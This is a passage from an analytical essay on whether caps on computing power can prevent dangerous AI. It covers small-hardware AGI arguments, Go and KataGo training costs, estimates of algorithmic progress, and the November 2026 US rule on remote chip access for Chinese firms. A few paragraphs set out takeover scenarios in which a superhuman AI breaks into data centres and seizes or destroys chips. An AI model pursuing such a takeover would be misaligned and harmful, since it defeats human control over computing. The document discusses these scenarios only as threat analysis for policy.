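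The engineer's education also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that made the brain able to learn. If researchers had to repeat even a small part of that search by trial and error, they could need far more computing power than anything in the table. Byrnes thinks they would not have to, because the instructions for the brain have to fit in a fairly small genome. He also sees the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as one learning mechanism repeated about a hundred million times, so a small team might work out its settings with some experimenting. But even short instructions can be very hard to find. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and none has produced a practically useful simulation.

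Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. According to another comment on the essay, storing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. Byrnes believes that the brain stores much less than its synapses could hold. He first estimated 10 gigabytes, then raised it to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised about 9,000 books nearly word for word. Even 100 gigabytes is more than a gaming card holds, but it would fit on two H100s.

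Graphics chips also reach their advertised speeds only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers. Brain activity is sparse, with most cells silent at any moment, and a commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that such chips would handle sparse work far less efficiently. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, told Byrnes that training would take about a thousand chips, mainly because of memory.

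Whether superhuman AI would need ten chips or a thousand matters a great deal to anyone trying to control computing power. A thousand H100s cost around $30 million in 2025, and MIRI's researchers thought inspectors might find a site of that size. If Cannell is right, a new algorithm that needs little computing power would make enforcement much harder but not hopeless.

### The precedent of Go

Go is the best-documented case of small projects matching what a giant company had done. DeepMind followed AlphaGo Zero in 2017 with AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. A neural network suggests promising moves, a search program examines where they lead, and the network learns from the results of games it plays against itself.

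AlphaZero needed thousands of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for several days. Facebook then reproduced the method as ELF OpenGo, using thousands of graphics chips for two weeks. Volunteers trained another version, Leela Zero, on their own computers. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which became stronger than ELF's final version after 19 days on fewer than 30 chips. David Wu, who worked for the trading firm Jane Street, estimated that he had cut the computation fiftyfold.

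| Training run | Chips | Length | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Thousands of TPUs | Several days | |
| ELF OpenGo | Thousands of graphics chips | Two weeks | About 28,000 (from Wu's fiftyfold figure) |
| KataGo, the run in Wu's paper | Fewer than 30 | 19 days | Under 570 |
| KataGo, third major run | 28, later 36 and 46 | 157 days | 6,730 |
| KataGo, latest version in 2022 | Spread over many machines | | At least 15,881 |

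The last two rows come from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which also showed that strange, deliberately misleading play can defeat these programs. At the speed Carlsmith gives for a comparable chip, the KataGo run in Wu's paper used fewer than 5 × 10²¹ operations, which would have fallen in the range the MIRI treaty leaves unrestricted. So within about two years of AlphaZero, a superhuman ability became available to people with hardware that hardly anyone would try to control.

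But DeepMind reached superhuman play first, using Google's chips, and published the method. Later groups knew that it worked and could concentrate on reducing the computing it needed. That sequence fits the view that control delays others. It would support Byrnes only if a group like Wu's had reached superhuman play before anyone with a large cluster. KataGo's history also shows that large amounts of computing remain useful even with efficient methods, since the version available in 2022 had used at least 28 times as much as the run in Wu's paper.

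Some of the savings should carry over to other problems. Wu attributes much of the speed-up to changes that are not specific to Go, and the rest to features designed for the game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) uses several of KataGo's ideas but cautions that their value depends on the game, because Go programs have to finish long games while chess programs may gain more from extra positions to train on.

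Go's supply of training data is harder to reproduce in other fields. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, and the rules determine who has won. Mathematics and programming come fairly close to this because their answers can be checked. Running a company or developing a drug does not, because each attempt is slow and the result is hard to interpret. An algorithm as efficient as Byrnes imagines would have to learn from few examples, as people do, and progress in Go is little evidence about whether anyone can build one.

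Byrnes also uses AlphaZero to argue that reaching the level of a skilled human from scratch takes a lot of work, but going far beyond it then takes very little. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, a critic notes that between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best, with less than three times the computing. The critic thinks that comparing two points in the same run exaggerates the speed, and that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one really takes 30 to 300 times as much computing.

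Those factors would make a large difference to a group with few chips. If training a human-level system took ten H100s two weeks, training that needed 30 times as much computing would take the same chips more than a year, and 300 times as much would take more than eleven years. The group would have to improve its algorithm or find more hardware, which whoever controls computing power could make hard to get. Nobody knows whether the ratios from Go apply to general intelligence, but the example shows that reaching human level with little computing power does not by itself mean that a superhuman system would also need little.

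### Small models and puzzles

More recently, *Less is More* (2025) by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau presented the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only seven million weights that repeatedly revises its answer. The paper tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model solved about 45% of the puzzles in the first version and 8% in the harder second version, better than several language models with thousands of times as many weights.

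The result shows that clever design can replace a lot of scale on a narrow task. But the model solves only grid puzzles, so it is closer to KataGo than to a mind that can learn any job. The comparison with large systems has also changed since 2025, because general models now solve nearly all of the first set and can use the same abilities to write software or read a contract. A small model would need some of that breadth to count as evidence for Byrnes's view.

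### Whether large clusters would get there first

No general capability has yet appeared first on small hardware. Developers with large clusters were the first to produce fluent writing, programming and broad scientific knowledge, and others later reproduced them with less computing power. This is a reasonable but limited reason to doubt that superhuman AI could be built on small hardware, because nearly all the examples come from one family of methods, and Byrnes never claims that a small language model will outdo a large one.

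He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when a technology could make its inventor rich, since many people are already looking for them. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Researchers have designed several alternatives to the Transformer that match it but don't do much better, which another commenter takes as evidence against a hidden breakthrough. The similar performance may mean that scale matters more than design, or that all these designs share a weakness that a different approach would avoid.

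The critic of Byrnes's timetable expects the new algorithm to work badly at first. An early version might need a thousand times the computing of a human lifetime to match top experts. If a lifetime takes 3 × 10²³ operations, that version would need 3 × 10²⁶, more than half of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Only the largest developers could run it. If efficiency then improved threefold a year, as MIRI's researchers assume for present methods, the requirement would take about six years to fall to a single lifetime. The critic claims only that someone with a much larger cluster would automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

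Evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements. Researchers who had found only some of them would have a system that was expensive or rather stupid, and other people would notice it. But copying the brain's algorithm may be like copying a steam engine part by part, where nothing may work until the last part is in place.

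In his 2023 post, Byrnes replied to the point about large clusters by arguing that far more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones, so a university group or a start-up may well find the algorithm. It might then improve the algorithm to human level on the machines it has, because rewriting the code for a huge data centre and persuading someone to pay would take time. This is plausible if the algorithm needs only ten chips. If it needs a thousand times as many at first, the group will have to look for a partner with a large cluster, and whoever controls computing power will hear about the project.

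The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how efficient the first working version would be. The history of AI supports the critic, since early versions of a method have usually been inefficient. Byrnes thinks the algorithm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says that nobody knows.

### Whether running it at greater scale removes the danger

If a small group found the algorithm, a large developer could adopt it and run it on far more chips. At Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second for a human-level system, and ignoring memory limits, ten H100s could run about 200 copies. Google alone had the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to run about a hundred million copies. If larger versions are more capable, the large developer would also have better systems.

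That preserves the controller's lead and limits how much AI others can run, but not how capable that AI can be. This might satisfy a state worried about economic or military competition, but it would do little to reassure one worried that someone might design a pandemic, because Byrnes thinks one or a few systems with the scientific ability of a great researcher could probably do that.

Byrnes doubts that the large developer would use its extra copies for defence, though it could. He observes that governments and companies already have plenty of intelligent people, yet they still have not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They may fail to agree, or they may not try.

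The reply also assumes that the large developer learns of the algorithm. If the inventors keep it secret, the developer has nothing to scale up, and if they publish it, thousands of other people can adopt it just as quickly. On Byrnes's timetable, the inventors could go from an obscure result to a superhuman system within two years, and perhaps within one training run. Their system could then try to break into other people's data centres and take over the chips there, including the controller's. Such a takeover depends on several of Byrnes's most doubtful claims all being true, and the controller's data centres would be harder to break into if it had used its own advanced AI to secure them.

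If a gaming card were enough to build superhuman AI, an AI system that controlled most of the world's chips could still face rivals. To prevent them, it would have to watch or disable nearly every powerful computer, including those in homes, or stop people from doing the research. Byrnes imagines an AI that breaks into every data centre and secures or destroys the chips. He notes that it would already need overwhelming power to do this, and it would still not stop someone from building a rival on a home computer.

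Governments, too, would be left with trying to control knowledge. Barnett writes that rules based on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers a radically more efficient method a more speculative route to that point than ordinary progress. Byrnes thinks that stopping people from playing with toy models and publishing the results is so unlikely that it is hardly worth discussing. He would rather put the effort into learning how to make brain-like AI safe before anyone builds it.

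Restricting chips might even lead developers to find the algorithm sooner. One commenter on his essay expects developers who cannot buy more computing power to spend their money on finding better methods. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks excitement about language models drew people away from other approaches and set progress back by five to ten years. Neither supports the claim with measurements. If they are right, plentiful computing power has delayed the research that would make controlling it pointless.

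## How fast the computing needed for a given capability falls

Even if nobody finds a radically different algorithm, ordinary research keeps reducing the computing that a given capability needs. How long a cap can last depends largely on how fast this happens. Barnett quotes estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A developer with sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's treaty would leave unregistered, would have to wait about seven years at the slowest of those rates, or about two at the fastest, before it could match the largest training run on record.

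### How researchers measure the rate

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the compute needed falls. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to the compute, test scores and release dates of many AI models. Data for both methods is scarce because developers often keep their training compute secret and most tests become too easy within a year or two.

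The estimate also depends on the capability level chosen. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made better algorithms look less important, because early models could have reached it by using more compute. A harder target would have made algorithms look responsible for nearly all the progress.

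For language models, the usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It begins with a scaling law for the loss *L* of a model with *W* weights trained on *D* words of text:

*L* = *E*₀ + *A*/*W*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E*₀ has the same role as the 1.7 in the "Meek Models" formula, and the other terms shrink as the model and the data grow. The paper treats better algorithms as if they enlarged the model and the dataset, each by a constant percentage a year, and estimates those percentages from models published between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of about 3 each year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 64 after a later update. The total gain was about 22,000-fold, which implies a slightly slower average rate.

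This method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has objected that developers with more compute also tend to have better algorithms, so the data cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two, and the compute needed for a given capability could be falling several times more slowly than estimated.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid the problem of tests that become too easy. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

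*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls that year by a factor of *e* raised to the power Δ*b*/*k*. With estimated values of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, the factor is about 6.

The estimate of *k* is weak because Ho and colleagues had only twelve models to base it on, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Using the second generation, the computing needed falls by a factor of 4 a year, and using the latest, by a factor of 20. When extra compute seems to add little capability, the formula attributes most of the progress to algorithms. The full range of estimates runs from no progress to a factor of 50 a year. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most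 capable ones, they got a factor of 9 a year.

### Repeating a result and reaching it first

The highest estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to repeat a result falls once someone has achieved it. Followers have advantages that a pioneer lacks: they know the result is possible, may know roughly how the pioneer did it, and can often train on the pioneer's outputs. Progress at the frontier is different. It means how much further a developer could get with the same compute because its methods had improved. This is harder to measure because we would need to know how well old methods would have worked at sizes nobody tried.

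In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the treaty draft's first author, estimated how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. He used Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index by the firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten tests. For each five-point step on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. At six of the nine levels he gave any weight, the compute needed fell by a factor of between 9 and 26 a year. At the other three, the factors were 70, 210 and 30,000.

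The median across all of Scher's capability levels is a 16-fold fall in compute per year. His weighted average, calculated on logarithms, is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. That average depends heavily on the level with the 30,000-fold rate, and leaving it out reduces the average to about 25. The trend line for that level covers seven months of 2025 and begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but the difference did not come from a much better algorithm invented in that week. Scher found that the line stayed very steep without Grok 3, so that model alone does not explain the steepness, but a seven-month trend is weak support for a yearly rate.

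Scher's own overall estimate for catching up is 20 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. A commenter on his post objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, and that the method favors models that reason at length before answering, but agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catching up. Scher expected that matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, would take 20 times less compute a year later, while the commenter expected about 13 times less.

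Estimates published in 2026 still disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the computing needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. That estimate includes post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run on text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) questions the apparent agreement among three well-known estimates of 3 to 4. They support each other less than they seem to, because one covers the main training run, another is an informal guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the prices of open models.

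| Estimate | What it covers | Times a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Main training run, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms | 9 | 3–40 |
| Epoch AI's 2026 review | All training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Scher, overall judgement | Catching up | 20 | 2–200 |
| Scher, median and weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 and 57 | 2–30,000 across levels |

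The relevant rate depends on what the controller is doing. If a state withholds chips from a rival while its own companies sell ever better models, the rival has models to copy, so the higher rates are more relevant. Under a treaty like MIRI's, nobody would have trained the dangerous model, so there would be no such model to copy. The lower rates fit that case better, and the treaty's ban on research should reduce them further.

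### How long it takes to close a gap

Take the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 as *N*, the compute a capability needs. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, half their 8-bit speed. Running for a year at 40% of that, they supply about 2 × 10²³ operations, which is *E*. The requirement therefore has to fall 2,500-fold before the cap fails. If it falls by a factor *g* each year, the earlier formula for a follower's delay becomes

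years until the cap fails = ln(*N*/*E*) / ln *g*

The table also includes a thousand hidden H100s, which MIRI's researchers were unsure inspectors could find. The computing needed would have to fall only 40-fold for those chips to be enough.

| Fall in compute needed, times a year | Years for 16 H100s | Years for 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
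| 60 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

These are the times until the run could start, and it would finish a year later. The calculation also assumes that the first attempt succeeds and that no chips are used for experiments beforehand.

The target is a guess, since nobody knows whether a dangerous capability takes as much compute as Grok 4 or far more. If it needed a hundred times as much, sixteen H100s would become sufficient about 4.2 years later at the slowest rate in the table and 1.1 years later at the fastest. Uncertainty about the rate has a larger effect. Across Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times a year, the wait until sixteen H100s are enough runs from eleven years down to two.

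The table assumes that hardware doesn't improve. That assumption suits a treaty that limits computing capacity, because better chips would count against the same limit, but not someone with a fixed budget. If the same money also bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, as in the "Meek Models" calculation, the seven years would shrink to about five and a half.

A constant rate is the most doubtful assumption. If the computing needed fell by a factor of 60 every year, it would fall by a factor of almost 800 million in five years. Grok 4's training run would then take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which one H100 could perform in roughly eleven minutes. This is very hard to believe, and it suggests that the fastest measured rates come from a period when followers were copying a few expensive models, and that these rates could not continue for long. A longer record supports the rate of 3 times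 a year, but most of that record predates the recent improvements in post-training.

The calculation also assumes that improvements work equally well at every scale and that the restricted developer gets all of them. If either assumption fails, the cap lasts longer.

### Improvements that need scale

Epoch AI's review estimates that methods become 10 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, should be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The review notes that this is odd, because the two designs are not that different. It suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help large models more than small ones.

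Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the earlier 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced its newer parts with older ones, one at a time. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From other papers, they estimated that improvements they had not tested accounted for less than another tenfold. The combined gain was therefore less than 100-fold, so most of the supposed 22,000-fold gain did not appear in small models.

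Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extended these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, which was far less than the largest models used, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that gain came from two changes: the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads.

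If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using more compute, and someone restricted to small models would have seen little of it. A gain of less than a hundredfold in eleven years is at most 1.5 times a year, and at that rate a 2,500-fold gap takes about 19 years to close. But sixteen H100s running for a year supply more than 10²³ operations, the scale to which the paper extends its trends, so their owner would already get the full benefit of both changes. Only improvements that need still larger runs would be out of reach. The trends are also uncertain, because none of the paper's experiments used more than about 10¹⁸ operations.

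Sanderson, Foley and colleagues studied the same question with chip restrictions in mind in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). From published results, they estimated that the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 20 to 50, and that "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a small part of the model for each word, cut it by a factor of 7 to 11. They classified both as dependent on scale, and mixture of experts helped most in runs above 10²³ operations. The improvements that worked at every scale were smaller, typically a factor of about 1.7.

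They also trained small language models of two sizes, each for 50,000 steps, with and without particular changes. Each figure in the table is the compute the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the modified model needed. A figure above 1 means the change helped.

| Change | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals inside the network in a stable range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
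| Rotary embeddings (a better way to encode word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to do the same arithmetic) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (skips some comparisons between words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two changes made the smaller model worse and made almost no difference to the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as the pattern expected from improvements that need scale. The evidence is weak, since neither change ever helped and the larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller. The paper also reports that, at the larger size, the model with sparse attention had a lower final loss than the unmodified model, which does not fit a figure below 1.

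The first three changes do not fit the paper's categories neatly either. They were supposed to help equally at every scale, but their combined benefit fell by almost half as the model grew. If the benefit kept shrinking as models grew, some improvements would favour developers with little compute. The experiments do support the paper's more modest conclusion that a developer with few chips can still make progress.

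### What DeepSeek-V3 shows

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are less powerful than H100s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s, eleven times as many. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

Epoch AI regarded the saving as impressive but not highly unusual, because the compute needed for a given performance had been falling quickly. Both models date from 2024, so a threefold fall each year would not explain an elevenfold difference. Part of the difference may be due to Llama's inefficiency. The commenter who disputed Scher's results said Llama's makers had used a lot of compute to compensate for inefficient methods.

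DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a developer with restricted access to chips can get close to the frontier. It is much weaker evidence of what a developer under a strict cap could do. The training run used 2.8 million H800 hours, excluding DeepSeek's earlier experiments. Sixteen H800s would need about twenty years to complete it. DeepSeek's main innovations also work at the largest scales, so developers with more chips could adopt them to improve their own models.

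### What it costs to find an improvement

An improvement that is useful only at large scale may still be discoverable at small scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, it gives the total compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and how powerful the hardware was.

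The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could repeat them all in under two hours. FlashAttention took about fifteen times as many operations as the Transformer. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computing, usually because they did the same arithmetic more efficiently and needed only a brief test. Some of these nine still required many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, used hardware equal to about fifty H100s.

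Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if no research project could have used more compute than it took to train GPT-2. The share was also about half with a limit of eight H100s per project. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

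Barnett counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations may represent much more or less than half of the progress. The Transformer, by far the most valuable innovation in the other studies, could still have been developed under both caps. On the other hand, his totals leave out failed experiments, later work to confirm that an idea works in large models, and whatever the closed American laboratories found but did not publish.

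The compute used to develop innovations is also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount. If that continued, a typical one in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ operations and use hardware equivalent to about a thousand H100s. A cap at that level might then slow research considerably. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had it. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for improvements that suited the chips they had.

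Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, draws a different conclusion from the experiments he ran with Sanderson. He guesses that perhaps 99% of the gain from better algorithms has come from innovations that needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. If so, hardware controls would slow progress by making the next one harder to find. Davidson points out that algorithms kept improving while experiments near the frontier became rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show which ideas will work at scale.

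Barnett's figure for the Transformer fits Josephson's claim better if "a lot" means a lot for the time, since 4 × 10¹⁹ operations was a large amount in 2017, but it does not fit if "a lot" means a lot by today's standards. It is uncertain whether the next major improvement will need as much compute, relative to the frontier, as the Transformer did. If it does, a developer with sixteen chips will probably not find it, but could still use it after someone else publishes it. The years in the closing-time table therefore depend at least as much on research being shared freely as on the restricted developer's own ability.

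### Running a capable model on a gaming card

The wait is much shorter for people who only want to run a model. According to Epoch AI, a single top-end gaming card that costs under $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, can run open-weight models that match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The true delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

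Running costs have fallen quickly too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The total cost of an answer has fallen less than the price per token, because many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The price per token fell 82-fold a year by Scher's weighting, but he cites another study that counted all the tokens a model used and found a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

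The same trade-off affects the estimates for training. As one check, Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests. But it cost more to run, because it used many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token. Some of the apparent progress in training therefore comes from the developer moving computing from training to use.

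This leaves whoever controls large data centres with more influence over how much AI others can run. Long reasoning also makes each copy slower on weak hardware, and tasks that take an AI agent hundreds of steps multiply the computing needed. Meanwhile, owners of modern data centres are getting more work from their chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run such agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

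Scher doubts that running costs offer much protection against the worst misuse. He cites a paper in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and at that price a criminal can afford to run a model for a long time. A commenter on his post replied that running costs do matter for most commercially useful work.

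## Whether chips and rented computing can be denied: US controls and Chinese developers

To maintain a cap, the controller has to contend with falling compute requirements and also hold down *E*, the compute that others can gather without its consent. The largest attempt to hold down *E* is the American effort to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, which are well funded and have tried every other source they could find.

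### Four years of controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. From then on, exporters needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company took delivery elsewhere. BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

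US policy has changed direction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and controlled the weights of some models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in January 2026 it loosened the older controls too. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the best. BIS would now decide case by case, on conditions that included a cap on volume. But the Hindustan Times reports that China then effectively blocked H200 imports to make its companies buy Chinese chips.

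Meanwhile, Chinese companies had found that they could rent access to chips they could not buy. The 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly mention selling such an entity computing time on chips that stayed abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this mostly to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, though some of the chips probably went on to China.

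### What the November 2026 rule requires

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule against this practice, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50). According to the announcement (BIS 2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The announcement refers to AI chips as "super intelligence" chips, the American government's current term for them.

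Anyone who supplies advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives more than a set amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at its rated 8-bit speed, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

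A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of frontier developers. On the assumptions used above for sixteen H100s, it could perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, half of what training GPT-4 took and a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. It could still complete DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months. The limit applies to each data centre, or to several together if a network joins them into a single pool, so a developer could still rent smaller amounts at unconnected sites.

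"Knowledge" includes things an exporter should have found out. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the exporter has to obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide these results, BIS will presume that the exporter knew. The rule also covers indirect service, as when a Singaporean company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company.

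The rule covers some chips that left the United States long ago. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence even if its chips are already installed, and even if it bought them from someone other than the original exporter, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators already serving such customers had 90 days to get a licence.

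| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Shipments already on their way must arrive to count under the old rules |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit must have a licence |

Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS guidance of 1 December confirmed the February deadline and said each request would be considered individually. The rule lists no factors that would count for or against an applicant. An operator that continues without a licence faces "future export restrictions". This threat is most serious for an operator that wants to expand or needs replacements, since nobody can recall the chips it already has.

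A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are especially likely to pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month.

The rule has two larger gaps. It exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content and may not include generative models. It also does not currently apply to data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent computing power in Virginia that it can no longer rent in Malaysia. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, expects BIS to clarify this.

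The new rule's legal basis is open to dispute. Anyone who challenges it in court can quote BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule already barred exports to a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the centre's compute. It is asking exporters who read the rule differently to report themselves.

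### Where Chinese developers get their compute

Chinese developers have four sources of computing power: chips made for Chinese designers, foreign chips they bought legally, chips they rent abroad and smuggled chips. The two available estimates roughly agree on how much they rent.

| Source | ChinaTalk, all compute | ChinaTalk, compute usable for frontier training | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
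| Rented abroad | About 20% | About 33% | Nearly 25% |
| Smuggled | Not separated | Not separated | About 20% |
| Domestic chips and legal imports | Not separated | Not separated | About 55% (the remainder) |

The figures in the last column come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as reported by the Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk's two figures differ because rented chips are usually in large clusters, while Chinese-made chips are more often spread over small ones. A developer preparing a frontier training run needs many chips in one place, so losing the rented chips would hurt it more than their share of the total suggests.

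The difference between "about a fifth" and "nearly a quarter" is too small to mean much. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of all Chinese compute was rented, then lowered its estimate to a fifth in November after building a new model. That revision is a better guide to the uncertainty than the gap between the two organisations' estimates. The categories also overlap. If an intermediary obtains chips under false pretences and then rents them to a Chinese company from a Malaysian data centre, an analyst could reasonably count them as either rented or smuggled.

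ChinaTalk estimates the rented pool at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. It warns that such numbers are illustrative. They imply about 3.6 million H100-equivalents usable for frontier training and roughly 6 million in all.

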